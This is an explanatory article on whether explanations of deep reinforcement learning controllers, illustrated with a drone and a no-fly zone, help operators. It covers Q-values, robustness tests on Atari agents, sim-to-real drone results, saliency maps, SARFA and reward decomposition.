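# Explaining deep reinforcement learning controllers to their operators: does it improve understanding, trust and reliability?

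## Learned controllers, their operators and what an explanation is for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network to earn as much reward as possible over time. The result can control a vehicle, an aircraft or a video game character; in game experiments, researchers usually call it an agent. Its rule for choosing actions is stored in many numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give people a usable account of that rule. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field.

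Operators, who supervise a controller, work beside it or approve its advice, are the people who most need such an account. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the strong claim that the lack of explainability is the main bottleneck for using deep RL outside simulation. These controllers are also brittle, meaning that a small change in their surroundings can ruin their performance. Describing this weakness to an operator does not remove it, and experiments are needed to find out whether the description helps anyway.

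### A drone and a no-fly zone

For example, a drone might have to reach a target on the far side of a no-fly zone. At each moment the controller receives a *state*, a list of features such as the drone's position and speed, the direction of the target and the distance to the edge of the zone. It then picks an *action*, here a heading for the next stretch of flight. The drone moves, perhaps with the wind pushing it sideways, and the controller receives a new state and a *reward*. The designer might award 20 points for the move that reaches the target, and deduct 50 for a move into the zone and 1 for any other move. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over the flight. The controller learns to detour around the zone, though nobody programs it to, because flights without a detour score badly.

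A turn made now may pay off only several moves later, so the controller needs a way to credit present actions with future rewards. The Q-value does this. It is the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. Qing and colleagues give its recursive form, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

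Here *R(s,a)* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum selects the best action available in that state. 𝔼 averages over the next states that could result from chance events such as a gust. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With γ at 0.9 and no wind, the value of each move can be worked out backwards from the target. The last move is worth 20. With two moves to go, the next move is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. If the drone is just short of the zone, flying straight on enters the zone and leaves one more move, so that action is worth −50 + 0.9 × 20 = −32. Turning north goes round the edge and leaves two more moves, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3, and the policy turns north. If the designer had set the penalty for the zone at 2 instead of 50, flying straight on would be worth 16, and the best policy would cut through.

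An operator who sees 14.3 beside −32 can tell which action the controller rates higher and by how much, but not why. Each action's number combines the penalty, the length of the detour and, on a windier day, the risk of drifting.

A table could hold the Q-values of a toy problem like this one, but a real drone meets far too many states, so a neural network has to approximate the values. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q-values by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and then takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in limited steps, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. An explanation of a DQN controller can therefore show a Q-value for every action, while a PPO controller normally provides only action probabilities and a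 single estimate of how good the present state is. Value-based methods such as DQN also need a short list of separate actions, as Qing and colleagues point out, so a drone that varies its throttle and tilt continuously is more likely to have a policy-based controller.

### What the operator does

An operator supervising a drone watches it fly itself, often while monitoring other drones, and can override it. In a shared task, the operator and the controller both act during the same flight. An operator who approves advice sees a proposed route and must accept it before the drone follows it.

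The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes similar distinctions in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sorts applications into levels. At Level 1, the human makes every decision and carries out every action, with support from the system. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, while the human keeps full oversight and can override it. EASA divides this level into cooperation, where the split of tasks is fixed in advance, and collaboration, where the human and the system can reassign tasks as they go. In its example of collaboration, the system manages speed during a descent, using throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with either a remote human as safeguard or no human at all. EASA postponed reinforcement learning in Issue 02. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue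 03 that covers both reinforcement learning and Level 3, and accepted comments on it until August 12.

The operator's role determines what an explanation must cover and how quickly it is needed. Someone approving a route needs to judge that one proposal. A partner in a shared task needs to know what the controller will do next, early enough to adjust their own actions. A supervisor mostly needs to know which situations the controller cannot handle, preferably before take-off, because there may be only seconds to read an explanation once a drone is drifting towards the zone. EASA's definition of explainability reflects these needs by asking for understandable, reliable and relevant information with appropriate detail and timing. In a separate paper on its approach to AI, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable means of override and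 recovery.

### What counts as an explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of the controller's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without changing the controller. One example is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. An interpretable policy needs no such account because a person can read the policy itself. It might be a small decision tree with the rule "if the zone is less than 200 metres ahead, turn north; otherwise, head for the target".

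Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable by design, such as rules, trees, equations and short programs, and another 34 on surrogates, which are readable models that imitate an opaque policy. The survey files both under "interpretable policy", but the difference matters to an operator. A drone operator who reads a decision tree is reading the controller only if the tree flies the drone. If a network flies it and the tree imitates the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and will mislead the operator wherever the two disagree.

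Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Saulières distinguishes explanations of a single action, of a sequence of actions and of the whole policy. An operator approving one route can manage with an explanation of a single action, such as why the drone turned north at a given point. An operator deciding whether to send the drone on next week's mission needs to know more about the policy, such as in what winds the drone stops going round the zone. Even many correct explanations of single turns may not answer that question, because the same turn may be a response to the zone in one place and to a crosswind in another.

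### The DARPA programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had that last operator in mind when it set up the programme that gave the question its present form and paid for much of the early evidence. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes test operators who must determine how and when to use an autonomous system in future missions, under conditions that often differ from the design specification. According to the call, users would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. In an update also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), listed users' questions to the machine, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

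The programme started in May 2017 and ran for four years. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams built explainable systems. Six worked on autonomy, where the learning problem was reinforcement learning. Three of those six also worked on data analysis, as did the other five teams. A further team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. One autonomy team, led by the Palo Alto Research Center, aimed to explain a simulated drone to drone operators and analysts. The evaluation plan compared people using a system with full, partial or no explanations, and added a control condition that used a state-of-the-art system without explanations.

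DARPA's programme also assumed a trade-off between performance and explainability, with deep networks at one end and decision trees at the other. DARPA had not measured this trade-off, and the programme's documents label the curve showing it "notional".

Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme's user studies had included about 12,700 participants by July 2021. About 10,800 completed an experiment on their own, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. These totals cover image classifiers as well as controllers, and few crowdsourced participants are likely to be trained operators, so there is much less evidence on operators of deep RL controllers than the overall total suggests.

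### From explanation to a more reliable system

An explanation may affect an operator's understanding, trust or reliance, and these terms are easily confused. *Understanding* is the accuracy of the operator's mental model, their working idea of how the controller behaves. The test is whether the operator can predict which way the drone will turn, given a new wind and a new zone. Gunning and Aha define their measure of understanding along these lines and keep it separate from satisfaction, which is the user's rating of the explanation. *Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the controller will do its job, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the operator does, such as leaving the drone in control, accepting its route or overriding it. Gunning and Aha put trust and reliance in one category, but an operator watching four drones may distrust one of them and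 still leave it in control.

*Reliability* is how consistently the task succeeds across the conditions that will arise in use. A post-hoc explanation cannot change the controller's own reliability, because the network still chooses the same actions. It might make the controller and operator together more reliable, but only if it changes what the operator does.

Suppose the drone completes 95% of its flights in calm air and 60% in gusts, the operator flying by hand completes 80% in either, and half of all days are gusty. The drone alone succeeds 77.5% of the time and the operator alone 80%. If the operator leaves the drone in control on calm days and takes over in gusts, together they complete 87.5% of flights. If the operator does the reverse, they complete 70%. Either way, the operator relies on the drone for half of the flights, so measuring average reliance or trust would not distinguish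 the better arrangement from the worse one. The operator needs calibrated trust, which is high where the controller performs well and low where it does not, and needs to act accordingly.

For an explanation to produce that gain, four things have to hold in a row. Suppose the drone's network locates the edge of the no-fly zone by a shoreline in its camera image, so that in fog it loses the line and strays across. The operator supervises with a display that highlights whatever the controller is using, and can take over at any time. Each link can break while the others are sound:

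1. *The explanation is true.* The display highlights the map coordinates, which the network in fact ignores. The operator reads the display correctly, sensibly concludes that fog is harmless and leaves the drone to fly into the zone.
2. *The operator understands it.* The display highlights the shoreline, as it should, but the operator takes the highlighted line for the planned route and never connects it with fog.
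3. *The operator relies on the controller in the right cases.* The operator could tell anyone who asked that the drone will fail in fog. It has just flown twenty clean missions, though, all of them in clear weather, and the operator lets it carry on.
4. *The joint result improves.* The operator takes over in fog and at no other time. Studying the display takes attention away from a second drone, which gets into trouble unseen, and as many missions fail as before.

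Gunning and Aha's own model of the process is similar. In it, an explanation revises the user's mental model, the better mental model improves performance, and appropriate trust and reliance replace the user's initial trust or mistrust. The first step is the weakest, because their measurement categories include the user's satisfaction with an explanation and its "goodness", judged against preset criteria, but no separate measure of faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation describes the process that produces the controller's actions. A fluent but false explanation could therefore score well on satisfaction.

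Joint performance can rise for reasons unrelated to the operator's understanding, so measuring it alone is not enough, even if it is what the operator's employer cares about. Suppose the invented numbers are changed so that the drone completes 90% of its flights in both calm and gusty air, against the operator's 80%. Any display that persuades the operator not to intervene will then improve the joint result, even if what it shows is false. The same display will do harm on the first foggy day, when the operator should take over but has learned not to.

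## Testing where the controller breaks

An operator will know to take over in fog only if someone has already found that the controller fails in fog, and twenty successful missions in clear weather won't show that. Testers can find such failures by changing one feature of the environment that is meaningful to people, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the scores. For example, they could fly the drone along the same routes in the same wind, once in clear air and once in fog. If the wind changed too, either change could explain a worse score.

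Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out this procedure for deep RL in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A tester can add or remove an object, or alter a property such as its position, and should pick changes that the controller is likely to meet in use. This differs from an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for altered pixels that fool the network. Witty and colleagues also recommend testing the controller in situations it could not have reached during training. A tester who has bought a controller may have no record of its training, and without one cannot tell whether it has already practised in a situation it could have reached.

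A score can also fall because the task has become harder. Fog makes flying harder for anyone, so a lower score in fog is a good reason for the operator to be careful, but it does not show that the controller learned the wrong thing. If the tester removes the no-fly zone and the drone still misses the target, difficulty cannot be the reason. For this reason, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, test agents mainly on simplified versions of Atari video games. The tester also has to check that the change really makes the task easier. Blüml and colleagues had people play the original and simplified games, while Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the changed version to see what score was attainable.

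### Working out the loss

Blüml and colleagues express each result as a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

*M* is the agent's score, and *R* is the score of a player who picks actions at random. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, a PPO agent scores 18 in the original game. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and the same agent scores −15. Random play scores −20.62 in both versions. The agent therefore beats random play by 38.62 points in the original game and by 5.62 points in the lazy enemy version. The performance change is (5.62 − 38.62) / 38.62, or about −85%.

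Subtracting the score from random play can reverse a conclusion. When the pins in Bowling are moved, the score of an agent called IMPALA rises from 45 to 62, but random play scores about 90 in that version, so the agent is doing badly.

The Pong agent fails because it relies on the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, to locate the ball. Watching the agent win would never reveal this, and neither would a saliency map, which highlights the ball and both paddles.

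### The agent that seemed to dodge

In the best-known case of this kind, a team in DARPA's programme trained a DQN agent to play the Atari game Amidar until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. In Amidar, which is much like Pac-Man, the player runs along the lines of a grid, earns points the first time they cross each segment and must avoid five enemies. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the agent would run towards an enemy and turn onto a side path at the last moment. The team wanted software that could explain such moves, for example that the agent turned west to avoid the enemy and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there.

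The software produced nothing sensible, and the agent showed no consistent reaction to the imagined changes. After much debugging, the team began to suspect the agent instead of the software. They ran the game with fewer or no enemies, with parts of the board already painted, and with the player moved elsewhere. The score "plummeted" each time.

Witty and colleagues, who included two members of the team, had published measurements in 2018 using a copy of Amidar that let them edit the board before play began. In their leading example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent with less to do. When they filled in one to four segments or started the player in a random place, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the game without crossing any segment.

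The network also overestimated the value of every kind of unfamiliar state tested, whereas its errors on the normal board were small and fell evenly on both sides of zero. An operator watching the Q-values would have seen encouragingly high values just as the agent was about to fail.

A low score with enemies removed is weak evidence of what the original agent had learned, because even an agent trained on that version did badly. Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each changed version and compared their rewards with the original agent's reward on the normal board. The new agents reached 77% of that reward with segments filled and 90% with random starting places, so good scores were possible in both versions. With enemies removed, the new agent reached only 14%, although fewer enemies should make the game easier.

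### Can a memorised policy be explained?

Druce and colleagues concluded that their agent had memorised good choices for particular states and had no general rule for choosing, which made its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says to, and who does not know what they would have done in a different situation because the script does not cover it.

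This claim is too strong, because a memorised response still has a cause. Something in the image made the network choose west, and a tester can look for it by altering parts of the image until the choice changes. But there seems to be no cause that involves enemies and segments and stays the same from one board to the next. An explanation of one move could therefore be true but useless for predicting another. The team had hoped for an explanation about dodging the enemy, which would have been easy to understand but probably false.

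It would also have been true and useful to tell an operator that the policy as a whole plays well from the usual start but should not be relied on elsewhere. Witty and colleagues' data suggest a way to make that warning more precise. They found that performance was worse the farther a test state lay from the training states, as measured in the network's last layer. A warning light driven by this distance might help an operator without explaining any single move.

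A collapse in score also does not prove that an agent has memorised its moves. The Pong agent follows a general rule, which can be explained in one sentence about the opponent's paddle, and that explanation is enough to predict the agent's failure. An agent may also have learned the wrong goal. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey and can punch monkeys on the way, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritise punching over the rescue. When the monkeys and their coconuts are removed, PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0. If the misplaced priority is the cause, the agent's behaviour can be explained quite easily, and its operator would badly need that explanation. Further experiments are needed to find out why an agent fails the test.

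Druce and colleagues did not think all deep RL agents memorise, and went on to compare algorithms. CoinRun is a platform game that can generate endless new levels. After training on 10,000 levels, PPO succeeded on 90% of new ones and DQN on 80%. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the team varied the starting position over a much wider range in testing than in training. PPO kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in 92% of tests, and DQN in 82%. MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, did best of the three over stretches of up to 50 steps, the length of its planning window, but ranked between PPO and DQN over 500 steps. It also needed too much computation for the team to run it on anything more complex.

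A gap of ten percentage points in two simple games is a modest reason to prefer PPO. It also doesn't show which failures remain, and the operator of a controller that works in 90% of new situations still has to recognise the other 10%.

### Making Atari games easier

Blüml and colleagues extended the approach from Amidar to over 33 Atari games with HackAtari, a suite of more than 224 variations. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes the memory of the running game instead. To create the lazy enemy in Pong, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value shows the ball heading for the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the paddle stays put. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), reports that the colours of the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway occupy cells 77 to 86, and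 that some properties are stored in several cells. If a tester edits the wrong one, the game ignores the new value and overwrites it at the next step.

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three relatives of DQN. Each agent trained only on the original game, normally for 200 million frames, then played each version 30 times without further training. The main comparison covers 17 games. The text gives both 30 and 32 as the number of variations, and the appendix lists 32.

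For the human comparison, the researchers chose one variation in each of 15 games and recruited players online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper also gives inconsistent participant numbers. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but one passage in the main text mentions 134. On any of these counts, there were only about ten people per game.

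The table shows scores in the original game and after the change for six of the 15 games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player's figure coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
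| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People did better with the changes in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. The Bank Heist change adds police cars that chase the player, but it also raises the rewards. Blüml and colleagues count all 15 changes as simplifications, but their human scores do not support that for these two games.

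IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Some of the changes that caused these losses are trivial to a person. Colouring one boxer red made near-perfect agents lose. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, a change people often miss, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence than the drop in the agents' scores. All the human players played the original game first, so some of their improvement may come from practice, and they could keep learning during the variation while the agents could not. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve, and in Pong they lost heavily in both versions. These problems make the size of the gap between people and agents uncertain, but they don't account for an agent scoring zero in Kangaroo after its enemies have gone.

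Agents that receive a list or map of the objects on the screen, instead of raw pixels, lost less performance. One group of them, SCoBots, lost about 20% overall, the least of any type, and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected object-based agents. In Breakout, an agent that saw only the outlines of objects scored 259 in the original and 256 after the player and ball turned red, while pixel-based PPO fell from 391 to 4. Changes to how the game works still caused large losses. In Frostbite, the same type of agent fell from 290 to 4 when the ice floes it jumps between were lined up and held still.

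IMPALA still averaged above human level across the variations. That average compares it with professional testers playing the original games and leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so it can be high despite scores of zero in Kangaroo, Bank Heist and Seaquest. A large loss does not always mean that a person should take over. IMPALA lost 29% when the shields moved in Space Invaders and still scored far more than the human players did. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people did better than PPO, although PPO had been seven times better in the old one. An operator deciding when to step in needs to know how both the controller and a person score under the changed conditions, which the percentage loss does not show.

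It is also unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest its training method as a reason, and they write in the main text that it used a more complex network than the other agents. According to their appendix, however, the PPO agents used the same style of network. These results all come from Atari games, which have simple graphics and fixed rules and are very different from flying a drone in real weather, as Blüml and colleagues acknowledge.

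### Drones, vehicles and robots

When a controller trained in simulation first runs on hardware, it is tested without anyone having to design a test, because the physical world always differs slightly from the simulator. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator slightly varies properties such as mass, motor strength and delay between practice runs. The controller then has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range.

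Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect on real racing drones flying through gates on a figure-of-eight track. They trained a separate policy for each amount of variation and flew it three times for 12 seconds, with the battery running down from full to nearly empty over the three flights. These are the results for the smaller of their two drones:

| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight | Mean real speed |
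|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5 m/s |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 m/s |

The policy trained without variation performed as well as any in simulation but was useless on the real track. Training with a little variation removed most of the problem, but more variation made the drone slower. Without variation, the larger drone's performance also fell, from about 60 gates in simulation to between 8 and 13 in reality.

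A team relying on simulation would have chosen the wrong controller for other machines too. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without randomisation that survived 95% of simulated rides on the easiest level, slightly more than the randomised policies. On the physical robot, it vibrated strongly and fell over at once. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), a policy trained with full randomisation succeeded in 75% of difficult simulated drifting trials. The success rate fell to 46% when training did not vary the starting positions and rose to 80% when it left out random disturbances, but only the fully randomised policy worked on the real vehicle.

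Too much variation in training also does harm. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a small real drone hovered an average of 285 mm from its target after training with no variation, 100 mm with half the standard amount, 43 mm with the standard amount and 71 mm with 1.5 times the standard amount. A PID controller, which corrects errors by a fixed formula rather than by learning, averaged 28 mm. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking humanoid's forward speed was off by 0.35 m/s with a narrow range of variation, 0.20 m/s with a medium range and 0.27 m/s with a wide one. The widest range made the policy overcautious under normal conditions.

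Varied training may also reduce memorisation. Witty and colleagues found that starting each training game with 50 random moves nearly doubled their Amidar agent's reward on changed boards, whereas longer training made it slightly less adaptable. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust, drag, mass and starting position partly to stop drone-racing policies from "memorizing control sequences".

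Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest sign that this works. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, they trained a drone to fly through a tilted slot with 5 cm to spare on either side. It succeeded in 29 of 30 real attempts at tilts of up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper ones. Training had included only stationary slots, but when someone moved or rotated the frame during a flight, the drone adjusted and went through. In simulation, a version trained without randomisation could follow only much slower slots and lost sight of the fast ones. A memorised manoeuvre could not track a moving slot, so a statement such as "it climbed because the slot rose" has a good chance of being true of a controller like this. The Amidar team had been unable to find an explanation this likely to be true.

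The protection mostly ends outside the training range. Ferede and colleagues' policies for one size of drone crashed in nearly every simulated flight on the other size, even when trained with 30% variation, because the two ranges did not overlap. A single policy trained across both sizes crashed in 5.4% of simulated flights on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one, but flew somewhat more slowly. *RAPTOR* (2025) presents one policy for a wider variety of quadcopters. That policy could control a simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, although the ratio never exceeded 5 in training. The paper still reports limits to such generalisation. Tracking was excellent when the researchers capped a powerful drone's ratio at 5, so in that case keeping the drone within the training range solved the problem without any explanation of the policy.

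When developers can't predict the right range, they can collect data from the machine itself. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) does this for a legged robot, using a limited batch of real movements to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics and then retraining the policy inside that model. Early results of such adaptation can be poor. In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a full-size race car with simulated experience and 11 minutes of real driving data succeeded in only 37.5% of its test runs, though it failed less often with more data. An operator supervising a controller at that stage also has to keep up with a changing policy, and last week's list of its weak points may be out of date.

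Most of these experiments vary the machine's physical properties, such as its weight, motors or tyres. A drone that uses the shoreline to locate the no-fly zone could pass all of them and still enter the zone in fog. Wu and colleagues come closer to this case by testing the drone's vision. They replaced the illuminated frame around the slot with an unlit one, in cluttered surroundings that were new to the image-processing network. From 2 to 4 metres away, the drone got through in most attempts at steep tilts, but it failed more often from farther away or from an oblique angle. An operator can use this result without knowing anything about the network, by bringing the drone close and square to the slot before handing over control.

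## Choosing an explanation method: how the main ones work

Operators can learn from test results to keep the drone out of fog or to approach a slot head-on, but no test programme covers every condition a drone may meet in flight. In an untested condition, the operator has to judge the controller from some idea of how it chooses its actions. Explanation methods are meant to provide that idea, and each one suits a particular kind of question. For example, a map of what influenced the last turn is little use to an operator who needs to know where the drone will be in ten seconds.

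The methods also differ in what they require. Some need a Q-value for every action, which a PPO controller normally lacks. Others need a simulator, the training records or a reward that the designer split into parts before training. An organisation that buys a finished controller may have none of these, so it should ask for them before signing the contract.

### "What was it looking at?"

A saliency map of the camera image answers this. The cheapest kind uses the gradient, which for a controller with Q-values is

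$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial \max_a Q(s,a)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and the derivative measures how fast the largest Q-value changes when that input changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the derivative for every pixel, so the map can update in real time during a flight.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the maps are often hard to read. A gradient can describe a change with no physical meaning, one that moves the image towards something no camera would record. It also covers only small changes. If the network's output is the same for all zones more than 500 metres away, the derivative for a zone at 800 metres is zero, even if moving the zone to 100 metres would reverse the choice.

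Perturbation methods make a larger change and measure the effect directly. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and compare the results:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{i,j}) \right\rVert^2$$

*I* is the original image, *I′* is the same image blurred around the point (*i, j*), and *π<sub>u</sub>* stands for the network's raw scores for all the actions. If blurring the shoreline changes the scores a lot, the shoreline appears bright on the map. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the network must be run once per patch. For images of 80 by 80 pixels, Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map takes 256 runs instead of 6,400.

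Saliency maps can show when a controller relies on the wrong thing. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Atari frames with added "hint pixels" that gave away an expert agent's choice. The agents played well, but according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the saliency maps showed that they based their decisions on the hints. A drone that relies on the shoreline is a similar case.

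Other maps are harder to interpret. One Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. But their network has a memory, and they blur only the newest frame, so the network could still have used earlier frames to predict where the ball was heading. The map shows only what the newest frame adds, which may be much less than the controller uses.

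The choice of mask also affects the explanation. A black patch deletes an object from an Atari game with a black background, but on a picture of the sea it might look like a rock. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that the faithfulness of the maps depended on the masking colour, and that no method suited every purpose. They limited each method to settings that produced a map within three seconds. A drone flying at 7 metres per second covers 21 metres in that time, so the slower methods are better suited to reviewing a flight afterwards, at least without faster hardware.

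**SARFA.** Both kinds of map can highlight things that matter to the situation in general but have nothing to do with the action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show this with a chess position in which White's bishop traps Black's rook and queen. The earlier methods highlight White's queen, which plays no part in the trap, because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would improve a different move.

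Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The chosen action is *â*, and Δ*p* is the amount by which its share falls when the feature disappears. A second number, *K* = 1/(1 + *D*), covers the remaining actions. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their shares relative to one another have changed. If nothing has changed among them, *K* is 1, and larger changes bring it closer to 0. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

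$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the drone's Q-values are 2 for north, 1 for straight on and 0 for south, which gives north a share of 0.67. Masking the shoreline lowers north's value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so north's share drops to 0.21 and the shoreline scores 0.62. Masking the battery gauge lowers all three values by 2, so the shares stay the same and the gauge scores 0. A method that measured only the fall in north's value would give the shoreline and the gauge the same score.

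Now suppose a mast stands to the south, and masking it raises the value of south to 2. SARFA is designed to give such a feature a low score, because the feature affects an action the drone did not take. In this example it lowers the score only slightly, to 0.36 from the 0.39 the mast would have scored if *K* had stayed at 1. It is also debatable whether the mast should score low, since an operator who wonders why the drone did not turn south would want to see it.

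SARFA is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In the earlier no-fly zone example, turning north was worth 14.3 and flying straight on was worth −32. That gap gives north a share of almost exactly 1. Masking a feature that shrinks the gap from 46 points to 10 would lower the share by only about 0.00005, so the map would stay blank even though the feature matters a great deal. To prevent this, someone has to rescale the values before applying SARFA. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a different failure in a simplified Pac-Man. When little food remained, SARFA began to highlight features in directions other than the one the agent took. The paper suggests that *K* had come to dominate the score, but does not explain why the amount of food should cause this.

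Even a perfect map shows only locations, not whether the drone is following the shoreline, avoiding it or using it to find the edge of the zone.

### "Why this and not that?"

Reward decomposition compares two actions in terms of what the designer rewarded. Suppose the drone's designer sets separate penalties for time, safety and battery use. The controller learns a Q-value for each, and the total decides the action:

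| Route | Time | Safety | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −4 | −1 | −3 | −8 |
| Direct | −2 | −6 | −1 | −9 |
| Advantage of the detour | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 |

The detour's total is only slightly higher than the direct route's. Breaking the totals into parts shows that the detour is slower and uses more battery, but that its safety advantage outweighs both. It also shows that a small change in the safety estimate would reverse the choice. If the expected safety penalty on the direct route were −4 instead of −6, the direct route would score one point higher.

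The operator usually sees the parts as a bar chart, with one bar per kind of reward for each action. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which the agent moves left instead of moving left and firing. The gopher component favours the agent's choice by 0.396 and the ground component opposes it by 0.047, so the gopher component accounts for the decision.

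The parts add up because an average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the proof for any reward that is a weighted sum of components:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i\right] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i\right] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is one kind of reward, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight and π is the policy. This proof does not cover a reward that depends on a combination, such as a bonus for arriving on time only if the battery is above 20%. The designer would have to give that bonus its own bar.

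Every part must also describe the same policy. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains a separate network for each component of a robot's reward, and ensures this with the following target for each one:

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Each network learns from its own reward *r<sub>c</sub>*, but estimates future reward using the next action with the highest total value across all the networks. If the safety network used the action with the highest safety value instead, the safety bar would describe a drone that flies for safety alone.

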